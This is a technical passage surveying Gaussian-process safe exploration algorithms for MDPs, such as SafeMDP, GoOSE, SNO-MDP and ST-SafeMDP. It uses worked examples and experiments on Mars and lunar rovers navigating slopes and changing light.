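where μ and σ are the GP's predicted value and standard deviation, and β_t is a confidence factor that sets how cautious the agent is. It then keeps only the part of this range that overlaps with the ranges from all earlier rounds. This leaves a lower bound l_t(s) and an upper bound u_t(s). For states in the seed, the range begins as everything from h upwards, since the agent knows they are safe.

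Because of the overlap rule, lower bounds can only rise and upper bounds can only fall. Without the rule, a reading that is low by chance could lower the bounds around the agent and remove the certificate from a state the agent needs for its return.

The agent next forms the certified set S_t. A state belongs to it if some state s′ that the agent was already free to visit satisfies

l_t(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

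This is the test from Safe_ε, with the lower bound in place of the true value, which the agent doesn't know. The agent may enter only states in the admitted set Ŝ_t, which consists of the certified states that are at most one move from the previous admitted set and have a way back to it through certified states.

The agent could now measure anywhere in the admitted set, but most of those measurements would be useless for expanding it. It therefore looks for expanders, the admitted states where a good result could lead to a new certificate. A state s is an expander if at least one uncertified state s′ satisfies

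u_t(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 1 per metre and the nearest uncertified state is three metres away. A state with an upper bound of 2 is not an expander, because even a true value of 2 would guarantee safety only within two metres.

Among the expanders, the agent picks the one with the widest range of plausible values, since a reading there will usually be the most informative. It travels there by the shortest path through certified states, found with Dijkstra's algorithm, then takes a reading, updates the GP and begins the next round. The agent stops when there are no expanders left, or when it knows the feature at every expander to within ε.

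This procedure uses few measurements but can require a lot of driving. The state with the widest range may be at the far end of the explored region, and the next one back at the near end. A reviewer worried that the robot might go back and forth between two distant extremes, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the paths between measurements can be long. For a rover, driving may well use more resources than measuring. An engineer could choose among the expanders differently, for instance by preferring nearby ones, without making the agent less safe, because it stays on certified states whatever order it measures them in. But the proof that exploration finishes within a given number of measurements depends on choosing the widest range.

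### A line of five states

A small example shows the difference between certified and admitted states. Five states, A to E, lie in a row one metre apart. The agent starts at C. It can move between neighbours in both directions, except that a ledge between C and D lets it drop to D but not climb back. The threshold is 0 and L is 1 per metre. After some readings at C, the agent's lower bound there is 1.5.

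| State | Distance from C | Guaranteed value | Certified | Way back to C | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | −0.5 | no | yes | no |
| B | 1 m | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0 m | 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| D | 1 m | 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| E | 2 m | −0.5 | no | no | no |

B and D are equally close to C and have the same guaranteed value. The agent knows that D is safe, but it is not allowed to go there because it could not get back.

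Suppose the range of plausible values is −0.4 to 2.6 at B and 1.5 to 2.5 at C. Both states are expanders, since a high value at B would certify A as safe, and a high value at C would certify both A and E. The range at B is wider, so the agent goes there. If its readings narrow the range to 1.2 to 2.0, the value at A is guaranteed to be at least 0.2, and the agent adds A to the safe set.

The agent never needs to visit A, though, because the only uncertified state left is E, four metres from A, and no plausible value at A would guarantee anything that far away. C is now the only expander, so the agent goes back there and takes more readings. If the true value at C is 1.9, the lower bound will never reach the 2 needed to certify E. With ε set to 0.5, the agent stops once it has narrowed the range at C to, say, 1.7 to 2.1.

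In this case the last readings at C were wasted, since even certifying E would not have let the agent go down, because neither D nor E has a way back up. The test for expanders counts every uncertified state that a good result might certify, whether or not the agent could ever enter it.

But such readings can be worth taking. Suppose we add a ramp from E back up to C, and the true value at C is 2.3. Once the lower bound at C reaches 2, the agent can certify E. D now has a way back through E and up the ramp, so the agent admits D, and then E one round later. When the agent drops off the ledge, it relies on a state it has never visited.

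One reviewer asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs a way back. On the line without the ramp, an agent that dropped to D at the start would still be safe, but it could no longer visit B or learn anything about A. It might also run out of safe actions, because if E turned out to be dangerous and the agent could not stay at D, its only move would be unsafe.

### When the danger lies in the move

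So far the safety feature has described places, but on a hillside the danger is often in the move, since driving down a bank may be safe when driving up it is not. Turchetta and colleagues handle this without changing the algorithm. For every action a in every state s, they add an artificial action-state s_a and give it the safety value of the move. When the agent takes the action, it first enters s_a and then automatically moves to the state the action leads to.

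The agent can leave an action-state only for the state where the move ends, so SafeMDP allows a move only if the agent can get back from there. A rover on the edge of a crater needs this condition. The main drawback is a larger graph, since a map of 8,400 cells with four moves per cell gains roughly 33,000 action-states.

For a rover driving from s to s′, the feature is the height difference H(s) − H(s′), which is positive when the rover goes down and negative when it goes up. A limit on steep climbs is therefore a negative threshold. If the rover may rise at most 0.47 metres per move, the threshold is −0.47. A step down a one-metre bank has a value of +1 and passes, while the step back up has a value of −1 and fails. The transition model allows the rover to go anywhere, but the safety limit makes the bank a one-way drop, like the ledge on the line.

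The safety constraint in the published SafeMDP experiment limits only climbs, so the rover could drive off a ten-metre cliff if it had certified a gentle route back to the top. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had limits on both climbs and descents. SafeMDP could include a limit on descents as a second constraint on each move.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Turchetta and colleagues has four assumptions about the environment and the readings:

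- The feature is Lipschitz continuous, and the agent knows the constant L.
- The feature is regular in the sense that the kernel implies. Mathematicians measure this with a norm, a single number that is larger for functions that vary in ways the kernel treats as unlikely. The agent knows a bound B on the square of this norm.
- The noise in each reading averages zero, whatever happened before, and never exceeds a known size σ.
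- The seed contains at least one state, all its states are safe, and the agent can get from any of them to any other without leaving the seed.

The agent must also use the confidence factor

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ)

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure and γ_t is the most information that any t readings could provide about the feature.

For safety, the theorem guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the agent's path is safe, however long it explores. For completeness, it guarantees that with at least the same probability, after a finite number of readings the admitted set contains all of R\*_ε(S₀) and nothing outside R\*₀(S₀), the set that an agent with perfect readings could certify. The agent may or may not admit states in R\*₀(S₀) but outside R\*_ε(S₀), because accuracy ε may not be enough to certify them.

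The proof of safety depends on a single event: the true value of the feature lies within the agent's range in every state and every round. The confidence factor is large enough to give this event a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the event holds, every state the agent certifies is safe. The seed is safe by assumption. When the agent certifies a new state s from an old state s′, the true value at s′ is at least the lower bound there, and the true value at s is lower by at most L times the distance between them, so it is still at least h. The same argument applies to each later state. Because safety depends on one event, the risk does not build up with each step, as it does for an agent that is 99.9% safe per step.

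By similar reasoning, the agent can return safely to the seed from any state it admits, because each newly admitted state has a safe path to the states admitted in earlier rounds. It can also reach every admitted state from the seed, so it can travel safely between any two of them. Its search for a safe path to the next measurement therefore always succeeds.

For completeness, suppose that the agent has stopped finding new states but has missed one that it should have been able to certify, next to an admitted state s′ whose true value is high enough by a margin of ε. The upper bound at s′ is at least the true value, so s′ is an expander. The agent keeps measuring the expander with the widest range, and with enough readings every expander's range shrinks to ε or less. At that point the lower bound at s′ is within ε of the true value, which is enough to certify the missing state. The agent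 can therefore only stop finding states when there are none left to find. (The full proof applies the same reasoning to the states on the way back.)

The number of readings this takes is at most the smallest t for which

t / (β_t γ_t) ≥ C · |R\*₀(S₀)| / ε²

where C depends only on the noise and |R\*₀(S₀)| is the number of states in the region. The size of the region appears because, in the worst case, the agent gains only one state each time it finishes narrowing its ranges. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large, and since β_t and γ_t also grow with t, the bound on the number of readings at least quadruples. A feature that can change rapidly over short distances makes γ_t larger, so the agent needs more readings to learn it.

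Some common hazards break the assumptions. A reviewer of Turchetta and colleagues' paper pointed out that safety changes abruptly when a robot hits an obstacle, so no finite L is large enough. The reviewer also doubted that anyone would know L for a real problem. The experiment partly avoids this difficulty by not using L to decide what is safe.

### A rover beside a crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on satellite height data from the part of Mars that Moldovan and Abbeel had used. Their map covers a much smaller area, 120 by 70 metres, but is more detailed, with one-metre cells instead of twenty-metre ones. The rover starts on fairly flat ground at the top centre of the map. It cannot climb the hill in the top right, and it can enter the crater in the bottom right but not leave it.

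The rover can move up, down, left or right on the map. It can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, which over one metre is a rise of 58 centimetres. The safety threshold is stricter, at 25 degrees or 47 centimetres. (Moldovan and Abbeel allowed their rover to climb only 5 degrees, the most it could manage without slipping, so results from the two experiments are not comparable.)

The rover models the height of the ground with a GP, which also gives it a GP for the height differences that determine safety. Before any measurements, the height at any point has a standard deviation of 10 metres, but the kernel used in the experiment has a lengthscale of 14.5 metres, so neighbouring cells have strongly correlated heights. The difference between two neighbouring cells therefore has a standard deviation of only about 0.9 metres. This is still almost twice the permitted climb, so the rover cannot assume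 that any move is safe until it has measured the ground nearby.

The agent certifies a move as safe directly from the GP's range for the height difference, and uses the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. Its confidence factor is fixed and less cautious than the one in the theorem, so the theorem does not apply to this run.

The experiment compared SafeMDP with three versions of it that each lacked a part, and with an agent that moved at random. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

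| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move |
| No expanders | Made no unsafe moves but explored only a small part of the area |
| No way back required | Soon got stuck |
| No safety constraint | Crossed the edge of the crater and then attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

The version without expanders always measured the most uncertain move known to be safe, so it took its 525 readings on moves that were often unrelated to the boundary of the safe region. It followed the same safety rules as SafeMDP, so the difference in coverage shows how much the choice of measurements matters.

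The version without the returnability requirement never started up a steep slope, but it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next measurement, and its exploration ended there. In practice, returnability was needed, contrary to the reviewer's view.

The version without a safety constraint did check for a way back, but the check ruled nothing out. Its graph treats Mars as flat, so there is a way back from everywhere, including the bottom of the crater. This happens because SafeMDP puts all the uncertainty into the safety function. The graph contains no information about the terrain until the agent removes the moves that it cannot certify.

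SafeMDP explored the ground around the crater without entering the crater. It left some safe moves near the edge unexplored because the GP would have needed more data to certify them.

The experiment is good evidence that each part of the algorithm is necessary, but weaker evidence that a rover could rely on SafeMDP. It covers one patch of ground and includes no rival method designed to explore safely while keeping a way back. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the GP's settings to make the rover safe and reasonably thorough, which they attribute to the grid's limited resolution. A reviewer asked how sensitive the results were to those settings and how anyone would choose them for terrain whose heights are unknown. Choosing them would be difficult for a newly landed rover because it has no complete height map on which to test different lengthscales.

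## Adding rewards and goals to a separate safety function

A SafeMDP rover that has finished mapping the safe ground has collected no samples and has no destination. To give it a purpose, the problem needs a reward r(s) for each state, which the agent may not know in advance either. The agent can take noisy readings of both the reward and the safety feature where it stands, and it models each with its own GP. It looks for the policy that maximises

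E[r(s₁) + γ r(s₂) + γ² r(s₃) + …]

while keeping the safety feature at or above the threshold h at every step. The factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A step can now provide a safety reading that helps certify more states as safe, show how much reward a state holds, or collect reward that the agent already expects. One step sometimes does all three, but these aims often compete. An agent that only collects reward may spend the whole mission at a mediocre site because it never certified a better one nearby, while one that only certifies safety may map a large area that holds no reward.

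### Weighing the best case against the worst

*Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) presents SafeExpOpt-MDP, an algorithm motivated by NASA's Mars rovers. At the end of each Martian day, a rover sends panoramic images to Earth, where operators look for hazards and scientific targets and plan the next drive, usually shorter than 100 metres. The algorithm is meant to let the rover make these decisions itself.

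The algorithm sorts all states into three groups. The safe states are those that SafeMDP would admit. A state s is unsafe if some state s′ satisfies

u(s′) + L · d(s, s′) ≤ h

where u is the upper bound on the feature and L the Lipschitz constant. In that case s is below the threshold even if s′ has its highest plausible value. States that the agent has certified but could not return from also count as unsafe. All remaining states are uncertain.

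The agent then solves two ordinary MDPs. The pessimistic one treats every uncertain state as unsafe, which gives a value J_pess for each state, the reward the agent can expect if it never certifies anything more. The optimistic one treats every uncertain state as safe, which gives a higher value J_opt. The agent moves to the neighbouring safe state with the highest

J_pess + η (J_opt − J_pess)

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. The difference in brackets is the most the agent could gain by learning about safety. It is zero where the uncertain ground offers nothing better than the safe ground.

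Suppose that going west is worth 6 in both MDPs, while going east is worth 4 in the pessimistic one and 12 in the optimistic one, because there may be a rich site beyond the certified ground. With η at 0.5, going east scores 8, so the rover goes east. With η at 0.2, going east scores 5.6, so the rover goes west. η doesn't affect the rover's safety, because the rover only moves to states in the pessimistic set.

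This lets the agent learn about safety and collect reward. Both MDPs also add a bonus for places the agent has rarely visited, so that it learns about the reward.

The theory is weaker than SafeMDP's. The paper's theorem shows that, after enough steps, the agent's computed score comes close to the same weighted mix of the true optimistic and pessimistic values. It does not show that the agent ends up with a nearly optimal policy, or that it ever certifies the states it needs as safe.

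The experiments compared SafeExpOpt-MDP with SafeMDP and with Moldovan and Abbeel's method. The first test used 100 randomly generated 30-by-30 grids. The second used a 40-by-30-metre patch of Mars, and the third used a region 1.75 kilometres across near Holden Crater, which was once a candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover. On Mars, the rover received a reward of 1 for each step inside a region of scientific interest and 0 elsewhere.

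| Agent | Random grids (best possible = 1) | Small Mars site | Holden Crater |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel's method | 0.740 | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 0.841 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 1.000 | 63 | 458 |

SafeExpOpt-MDP received the most reward and explored the least of the three exploring agents in every test. Its lead on the random grids is small compared with the variation in results between grids, which was about 0.2.

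The Holden Crater results also show that the rover lost most of the reward because it did not know where the reward was. Knowing the safety of every cell in advance would have raised the total only from 67 to 78, while knowing the reward as well would have raised it to 458. Until the rover found the region of interest, all the ground around it looked equally safe and without reward, so it chose its moves at random, a problem that no method for learning about safety can fix.

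### Certifying only what a goal requires

Often the agent already has a destination, or another program can suggest one. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an algorithm that can be added to any method that picks targets without regard to safety. If the target is already in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. Otherwise, it collects safety readings until it can either certify the target or rule it out. If it rules the target out, it requests a new one.

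To rule a target out, the agent needs an optimistic set with a limit on how long it keeps hoping. A state s can belong to this set only if some state s′ that the agent can already visit satisfies

u(s′) − L · d(s, s′) − ε ≥ h

and if the agent could get to s and back through other states that pass the test. Once the agent knows the feature to within ε everywhere it can go, any state it still cannot certify drops out of the optimistic set. The search for a given target therefore always ends.

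SafeMDP takes its next reading at the most uncertain expander, wherever that is. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls this kind of expansion "undirected" in the optimisation method that SafeMDP grew out of. GoOSE first ranks the uncertified states by how useful they are for reaching the target, for example by the length of the best route through them. It then finds the highest-ranked state that a good reading could certify, and considers only the expanders where such a reading could do so. If all states rank equally, GoOSE chooses its readings as SafeMDP does.

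GoOSE can also certify more states from each reading. On a line of states where each one's lower bound is high enough to certify the next, SafeMDP adds one state per round. GoOSE repeats the certification step until it adds no more states, so it adds the whole line in one round.

SafeMDP's safety guarantee and its limit on the number of readings still hold for any ranking, even a bad one. If the region the agent can certify contains a safe path to the goal, the agent eventually finds the shortest one.

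Turchetta and colleagues tested the methods on 64 journeys across 16 sites on Mars, using maps of 100 to 150 cells a side with 10-metre cells. GoOSE found its first safe path with 30% of SafeMDP's readings and 13% of its travel. SafeExpOpt-MDP took 38% of SafeMDP's readings and had the least travel, at 0.7% of SafeMDP's. However, each round took five times as much computing as SafeMDP's because SafeExpOpt-MDP has to solve two MDPs, and it isn't guaranteed to find a path. GoOSE's ranking could include the distance from the rover's current position, which should reduce its travel, but the experiment did not test this.

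### Certifying first and collecting later

A target is less useful when reward is spread over the whole map and the agent doesn't know where it is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduces SNO-MDP, an algorithm with two phases. It first expands the safe region as SafeMDP does, taking reward readings along the way, and then looks for reward inside that region. In the second phase, the agent no longer has to consider safety, so it can use a standard method for unknown rewards, which is to plan as if every state had the highest reward consistent with its readings. This leads it to visit promising states until further readings show their actual reward.

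The split makes it possible to prove what the 2018 algorithm could not guarantee. With high probability, after a limited number of steps, the agent's policy falls short of the best policy within the certifiable region by at most

V_max · (δ + Σ / R_max)

Here R_max is the largest reward in any state, V_max is the largest possible discounted total reward, δ is the allowed probability that the safety estimates fail, and Σ is a bound on the remaining uncertainty about the reward. The limit on the number of steps is similar to SafeMDP's limit on readings multiplied by the time it can take to travel between two states.

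The first phase can last very long, so Wachi and Sui add a test, called ES², for stopping it early. The agent computes the best plan assuming that every uncertain state is safe and has the highest plausible reward, while every certified state has the lowest plausible reward. If this plan still stays in the certified region, the agent stops certifying. A variant called P-ES² weights each uncertain state by the probability that it will turn out to be safe. This usually ends the first phase sooner, but the near-optimality guarantee no longer applies.

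On a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain with a randomly generated reward, these were the totals as a share of what an agent with full knowledge earned:

| Agent | Share of best reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 81% |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 78% |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 59% |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 49% |
| SafeMDP | 34% |

No agent took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, the two-phase design earned less than the 2018 algorithm it was meant to improve on, so most of its advantage on this terrain came from early stopping. In the theory, the term Σ shrinks as the agent spends more steps in the first phase, so an agent that stops early has a looser guarantee, even though it earned much more in the experiment.

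### A cheaper estimator for the two-phase design

All these algorithms use GPs, which require the agent to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every reading. Computation time grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice as many readings take about eight times as long. Murali and colleagues keep the two phases but replace the GP in CoLSAFE-MDP, the most recent version of the design.

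It uses the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which is a weighted average of nearby readings. In the simplest version, the estimate for a state is the plain average of all readings taken within a distance λ, and readings from farther away count for nothing. With n readings within that distance, the true value lies within

β = Lλ + (σ/n) · √(1 + n) · √(2 ln(2|S| √(1 + n) / δ))

of the estimate, where σ is the size of the noise and |S| is the number of states. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every state at every step, and for the reward as well as the safety feature.

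The second term comes from noise and shrinks as readings accumulate. The first term, Lλ, stays constant. It is needed because the average includes readings from neighbouring places, where the feature may differ by up to that amount. With the settings from the paper's Mars experiment (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04, δ = 0.05 and 1,600 states), β is 0.146 after ten readings and 0.101 after a hundred, and it cannot fall below 0.08.

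In return, the computation is very light. Two earlier papers, *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), used the same estimator to tune policies through repeated experiments, but the time for each estimate still grew with the number of readings. In an MDP with a finite set of states, the agent can instead store a few running totals for each state. A new reading changes only the totals of states within λ, so the time to process it does not grow with the number of earlier readings.

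In the first phase, the agent looks for certified states from which it could move in one step to a state that may be safe but is not yet certified. Among these certified states, it measures the one with the widest range of plausible values. If there are none, it measures the most uncertain certified state. The phase ends when the range at every certified state is at most 2β̄ wide, where β̄ is a target accuracy that the user sets above Lλ. The second phase is much like SNO-MDP's.

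Besides a safety guarantee for the whole run, Murali and colleagues prove that the agent's eventual policy is within 2β̄/(1 − γ) of the best policy restricted to the safe space. This requires only a known Lipschitz constant, whereas SNO-MDP also needs a bound on the norm that its kernel defines. But the result can be loose. With γ at 0.99, as in the experiments, a β̄ just above 0.08 allows a shortfall of 16, when the largest possible total is 100 if rewards go up to 1. Murali and colleagues also have no counterpart to SafeMDP's proof that the certified region is complete when exploration ends, so it is safest to read their result as a comparison with the best policy inside the region the agent has certified.

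The main experiment used a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain on which slopes above 29 degrees were unsafe. CoLSAFE-MDP finished its first phase in 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP with ES², and its second in 35.04 seconds, compared with 75.85. Its first phase was almost 14 times as fast, but its whole run was only 2.4 times as fast. CoLSAFE-MDP's final policy earned an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.57 for SNO-MDP's. SNO-MDP entered one unsafe state and CoLSAFE-MDP entered none, although Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's original settings to get it to work.

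The paper also reports that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP with ES², 1,979 against 674. This comparison needs caution because the grid has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 cannot be the number of different safe cells. The lower count may also reflect the design of SNO-MDP with ES², which leaves states uncertified when it predicts no reward from visiting them.

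CoLSAFE-MDP saves computation, but Murali and colleagues acknowledge that it expands the safe region more cautiously and needs more steps. A slow Mars rover would lose more time on the extra drives than it saved in computing, but a fast machine that takes thousands of readings could save time overall, because the GP becomes slow with that many readings.

### One goal on a small grid

A made-up example shows how many cells each design certifies as safe on the way to a known goal. A rover starts in the middle of the left edge of a seven-by-seven grid, and the goal is three cells to its right. The safety feature is 1.2 in every cell, the threshold is 0, L is 1 per cell and readings are exact. A reading therefore certifies the cells directly next to the rover, at a distance of 1, but not the diagonal ones, at 1.41. All 49 cells are safe and every move can be reversed, but the rover initially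 knows only that its own cell is safe. For the designs that use rewards, the goal has a known reward of 1 and the other cells have almost none.

| Design | Cells certified before the rover sets off for the goal or reaches it |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | 49 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 49 |
| CoLSAFE-MDP (with λ below 0.2) | 49 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 12 to 16 |
| GoOSE | 10 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 10 |

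GoOSE takes one reading at the start and one in each of the two cells along the way. Each reading certifies three new cells as safe, so with the starting cell there are ten. SafeExpOpt-MDP takes the same route because only the optimistic MDP contains a worthwhile reward, and the best plan in that MDP is a straight line.

SNO-MDP with ES² does not steer toward the goal while it is certifying cells as safe. If it measures nearer cells before farther ones, it has certified between 12 and 16 cells by the time it certifies the goal. The best plan from every certified cell then stays inside the certified region, so the algorithm stops certifying.

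CoLSAFE-MDP can certify the whole grid only if λ is small. If λ is one cell, as in the experiments, Lλ is 1. The agent's lower bound for its own cell is then at most 0.2, which is too low to certify a cell one step away, so the agent never leaves the start.

The tie between GoOSE and SafeExpOpt-MDP depends on the straight route being open. Suppose the feature in the first cell to the right of the start is 0.8 instead of 1.2. That cell is safe, but a reading there guarantees only that the feature in the next cell is at least −0.2. SafeExpOpt-MDP still counts the next cell as uncertain, so the optimistic MDP sends the rover straight ahead. The rover cannot enter that cell, and every other safe move takes it farther from the goal, so it stays where it is permanently. GoOSE determines that another reading in the first cell would add no information, so it tries the row above or below and reaches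 the goal after certifying 13 or 14 cells. In Wachi and Sui's experiments, SafeExpOpt-MDP similarly got stuck at a local optimum in some cases because it had not expanded the safe region enough.

If the agent knows its goal, GoOSE is the better choice. The two-phase designs make more sense when the agent has to search for the reward, because an area that looks useless for one target may contain the best site.

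### What the four designs still assume

All four designs inherit SafeMDP's assumptions of a safe seed, fixed hazards and deterministic moves. Shinde and colleagues showed how much the assumption of deterministic moves matters by testing a version of GoOSE on a simulated robot whose moves went as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise ended in a diagonal cell. The robot checked the safety of each intended cell before moving, but it reached its goal in only 35% of the runs and entered unsafe ground in the other 65%. Their own algorithm allows for random outcomes, but it requires the robot to know the probabilities beforehand and assumes that they don't depend on the safety feature.

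Therefore, none of these algorithms can use a safety reading to predict how the agent will move. Suppose a rover finds that the sand ahead is soft, but not soft enough to trap it. The rover classifies the ground as safe and plans to cross it at normal speed, even though the soft sand will slow it down and may make its wheels slip.

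## Hazards that change over time and moves with random outcomes

In SafeMDP and its successors, once the agent has shown that a cell is safe, the cell stays on the list of safe cells. This works only if the safety feature never changes and every move ends where the agent intended. Near the Moon's south pole, a cell that is bright today may be dark tomorrow, and a solar-powered rover that is still there will lose power. On loose ground, a rover can aim for a safe cell and slide into the one beside it.

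### Certificates that expire

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) keeps SafeMDP's deterministic moves but lets the safety feature f depend on time as well as state. Its algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, requires f(t, s) ≥ h at every step t, where s is the agent's state at that step. The agent takes a noisy reading of the feature at every step, including on the way to its next target.

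The GP now covers both space and time. Its kernel is the sum of a place kernel, a time kernel, and the product of a place kernel and a time kernel. The place kernel in the sum can capture a lasting pattern, such as a crater floor that is usually dark, and the time kernel can capture a change that affects the whole map. The product links two readings only if they are close in both place and time, so the influence of old readings fades. Wachi and colleagues give the product a time lengthscale of 10 steps in their first simulation, which makes its correlation between two readings at the same spot 61% after ten steps and about 1% after thirty.

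To certify a state, the agent needs two Lipschitz constants, L_s for distance and L_t for time. If its lower bound at s′ is l now, it can certify s for k steps from now when

l − L_s · d(s, s′) − L_t · k ≥ h

Suppose the threshold is 0, both constants are 0.1, and the agent has just established a lower bound of 0.5 where it stands.

| Steps since the reading | Guaranteed value at that cell | Certified area around it |
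|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | within 5 cells |
| 2 | 0.3 | within 3 cells |
| 5 | 0 | the cell itself |
| 6 | −0.1 | nothing |

In SafeMDP, the area would permanently stay five cells wide in every direction. Here it shrinks by one cell per step unless the agent takes new readings, so a cell can lose its certificate even if it is still safe.

Wachi and colleagues exclude hazards that appear suddenly between steps, because no useful L_t would cover them.

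### Running out of safe moves

SafeMDP's check for a way back can fail when safety certificates expire. Suppose a rover enters a hollow that it can certify as safe for three more steps, and the nearest ground with a longer certificate is four steps away. SafeMDP would accept the move because every cell on the way out is certified when the rover enters. But the certificates expire before the rover gets out, and if no reading extends them, it has no permitted move left.

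The next cell must be safe when the agent gets there. The states that the agent may enter at step t should therefore be those from which it can move to a state it may enter at step t + 1. This definition is circular, since the set for t + 1 depends on the set for t + 2, and so on. ST-SafeMDP replaces the set for t + 1 with a cautious substitute, the states that the agent can certify for step t + 1 from what it knew at step t − 1.

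This looks only one move ahead, so it would still let the rover into the hollow. To make such traps less likely, Wachi and colleagues choose the agent's next state s_t by a worst-case objective:

maximise over s_t the minimum over all later readings of |Ŝ_t| + |Ŝ_{t+1}| + … + |Ŝ_N|

Here |Ŝ_i| is the number of states the agent may enter at step i, and N is the last step of the mission. The agent assumes that its measurements after this step will be as unhelpful as possible. Under the overlap rule from SafeMDP, a reading can never lower a bound the agent already has for a given place and time, so at worst it adds nothing. The total is therefore at least the number of states the agent may enter now, plus the number of those it can still certify at each later step without further readings. The paper's theorem presents this sum as the exact minimum, but the proof shows only that the minimum is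 at least this large.

High readings are especially valuable under this objective. In a long corridor with the constants above, a lower bound of 0.5 certifies 11 cells now, 9 one step later, and so on down to 1. The total is 36, compared with 64 for a lower bound of 0.7.

ST-SafeMDP doesn't compute the sum for each option. It looks at the neighbouring states that could enlarge the certified area and moves to the one with the highest

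predicted value + p · (width of the plausible range)

A high predicted value means a place is likely to stay safe for a while, and a large width means a reading there would be informative. With the simulation settings, an extra 0.1 of standard deviation counts as much towards choosing a place as an extra 0.85 of predicted value, so the choice usually depends on uncertainty.

ST-SafeMDP has a safety theorem like SafeMDP's, but there is no matching theorem that the agent will always have a safe state to enter.

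### Random maps and a lunar crater rim

The first simulation used 100 randomly generated 20-by-20 grids. At each step, the value of a cell rose or fell by at most a tenth of its starting value. The agent could stay where it was or move in four directions. Wachi and colleagues compared ST-SafeMDP with two GP agents with simpler kernels, one that left out time and one that left out the product of place and time. They also ran an agent that moved at random and one that ignored safety and went wherever it was most uncertain.

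| Agent | Runs with a failure, of 100 | Share of "safe" verdicts that were right | Share of safe states it identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 100% | 43% |
| No product of place and time | 25 | 85% | 36% |
| No time in the kernel | 36 | 78% | 28% |
| Ignores safety | 100 | – | – |
| Random moves | 100 | – | – |

The second simulation used a square kilometre at de Gerlache Rim, less than two degrees from the Moon's south pole, divided into 10-metre cells. Brightness was the safety feature, since the rover ran on solar power. The mission lasted about 15 days, in 200 steps of 1.8 hours. ST-SafeMDP took no unsafe actions, compared with 14 for the agent without the product, 17 for the one without time, 47 for random moves and 55 for the agent that ignored safety. However, it identified only 24% of the safe states, slightly more than the 21% and 22% identified by the two simpler GP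 agents.

Wachi and colleagues used real lunar terrain but had only five usable orbiter images of the site, so they generated the lighting for most steps by fading each image evenly into the next. A cell probably darkens much faster when the edge of a real shadow crosses it, which is close to the sudden change that the method excludes.

The agent also used a fixed confidence factor of 2, which gives a range of only 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. On the random grids it assumed an L_s of 0.1, although neighbouring values on such maps typically differ by about 0.5 if distance is counted in cells. The theorem therefore does not cover these runs, and their clean record is an empirical result. That record is good evidence for the space-time GP but little evidence for the worst-case objective, because no comparison removed that objective alone and the paper does not report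 how often an agent ran out of safe moves.

In later work on a simpler problem, the safe region may vanish. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) presents TVSafeOpt, an algorithm for tuning machines whose safe settings drift. TVSafeOpt can jump between settings, so it doesn't need a path between them or a way back. At each step it widens its previous range for each setting's value by the most that value could have changed, then takes the overlap with the GP's new range. If no setting can be certified safe, it stops. Li and colleagues also require the seed to be strictly above the threshold, because a seed that is only just safe would lose its certificate at the first step.

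On a simulated station with three gas compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than those of SafeOpt, the method for fixed hazards it is based on. However, they covered 40% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's cumulative shortfall in performance was 74.9% larger. A plant operator could accept stopping as the fallback if the machine can be shut down safely, but a rover in the dark does not have that option.

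### Other agents as the moving hazard

A hazard can also move because it is another agent. Zhu, Bıyık and Sadigh (2020), in *Multi-Agent Safe Planning with Gaussian Processes*, distinguish individual safety, such as staying off dangerously low ground, from joint safety, such as not colliding. Each robot learns the terrain with a GP and predicts the other robots' next moves by estimating from their behaviour how strongly each is drawn to high rewards or to unexplored places. In the experiments, a robot took only actions that it cautiously estimated to have at least a 70% chance of avoiding a joint accident, or the least risky action if none met that standard. On a Martian map with 19 other rovers that made no effort to be safe, it was much safer than a version of SafeMDP and visited slightly fewer new places. A 70% standard for each move is far weaker than SafeMDP's guarantees, but those guarantees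 are for a setting with no other agents to predict.

### Why a safe target is not enough

Zhu and colleagues' rovers also moved with random errors of known probability. To judge whether a move was individually safe, the researchers averaged the GP's cautious estimates over all the places where the rover might land. A move with two possible outcomes can therefore be judged safe even if one of them is unsafe.

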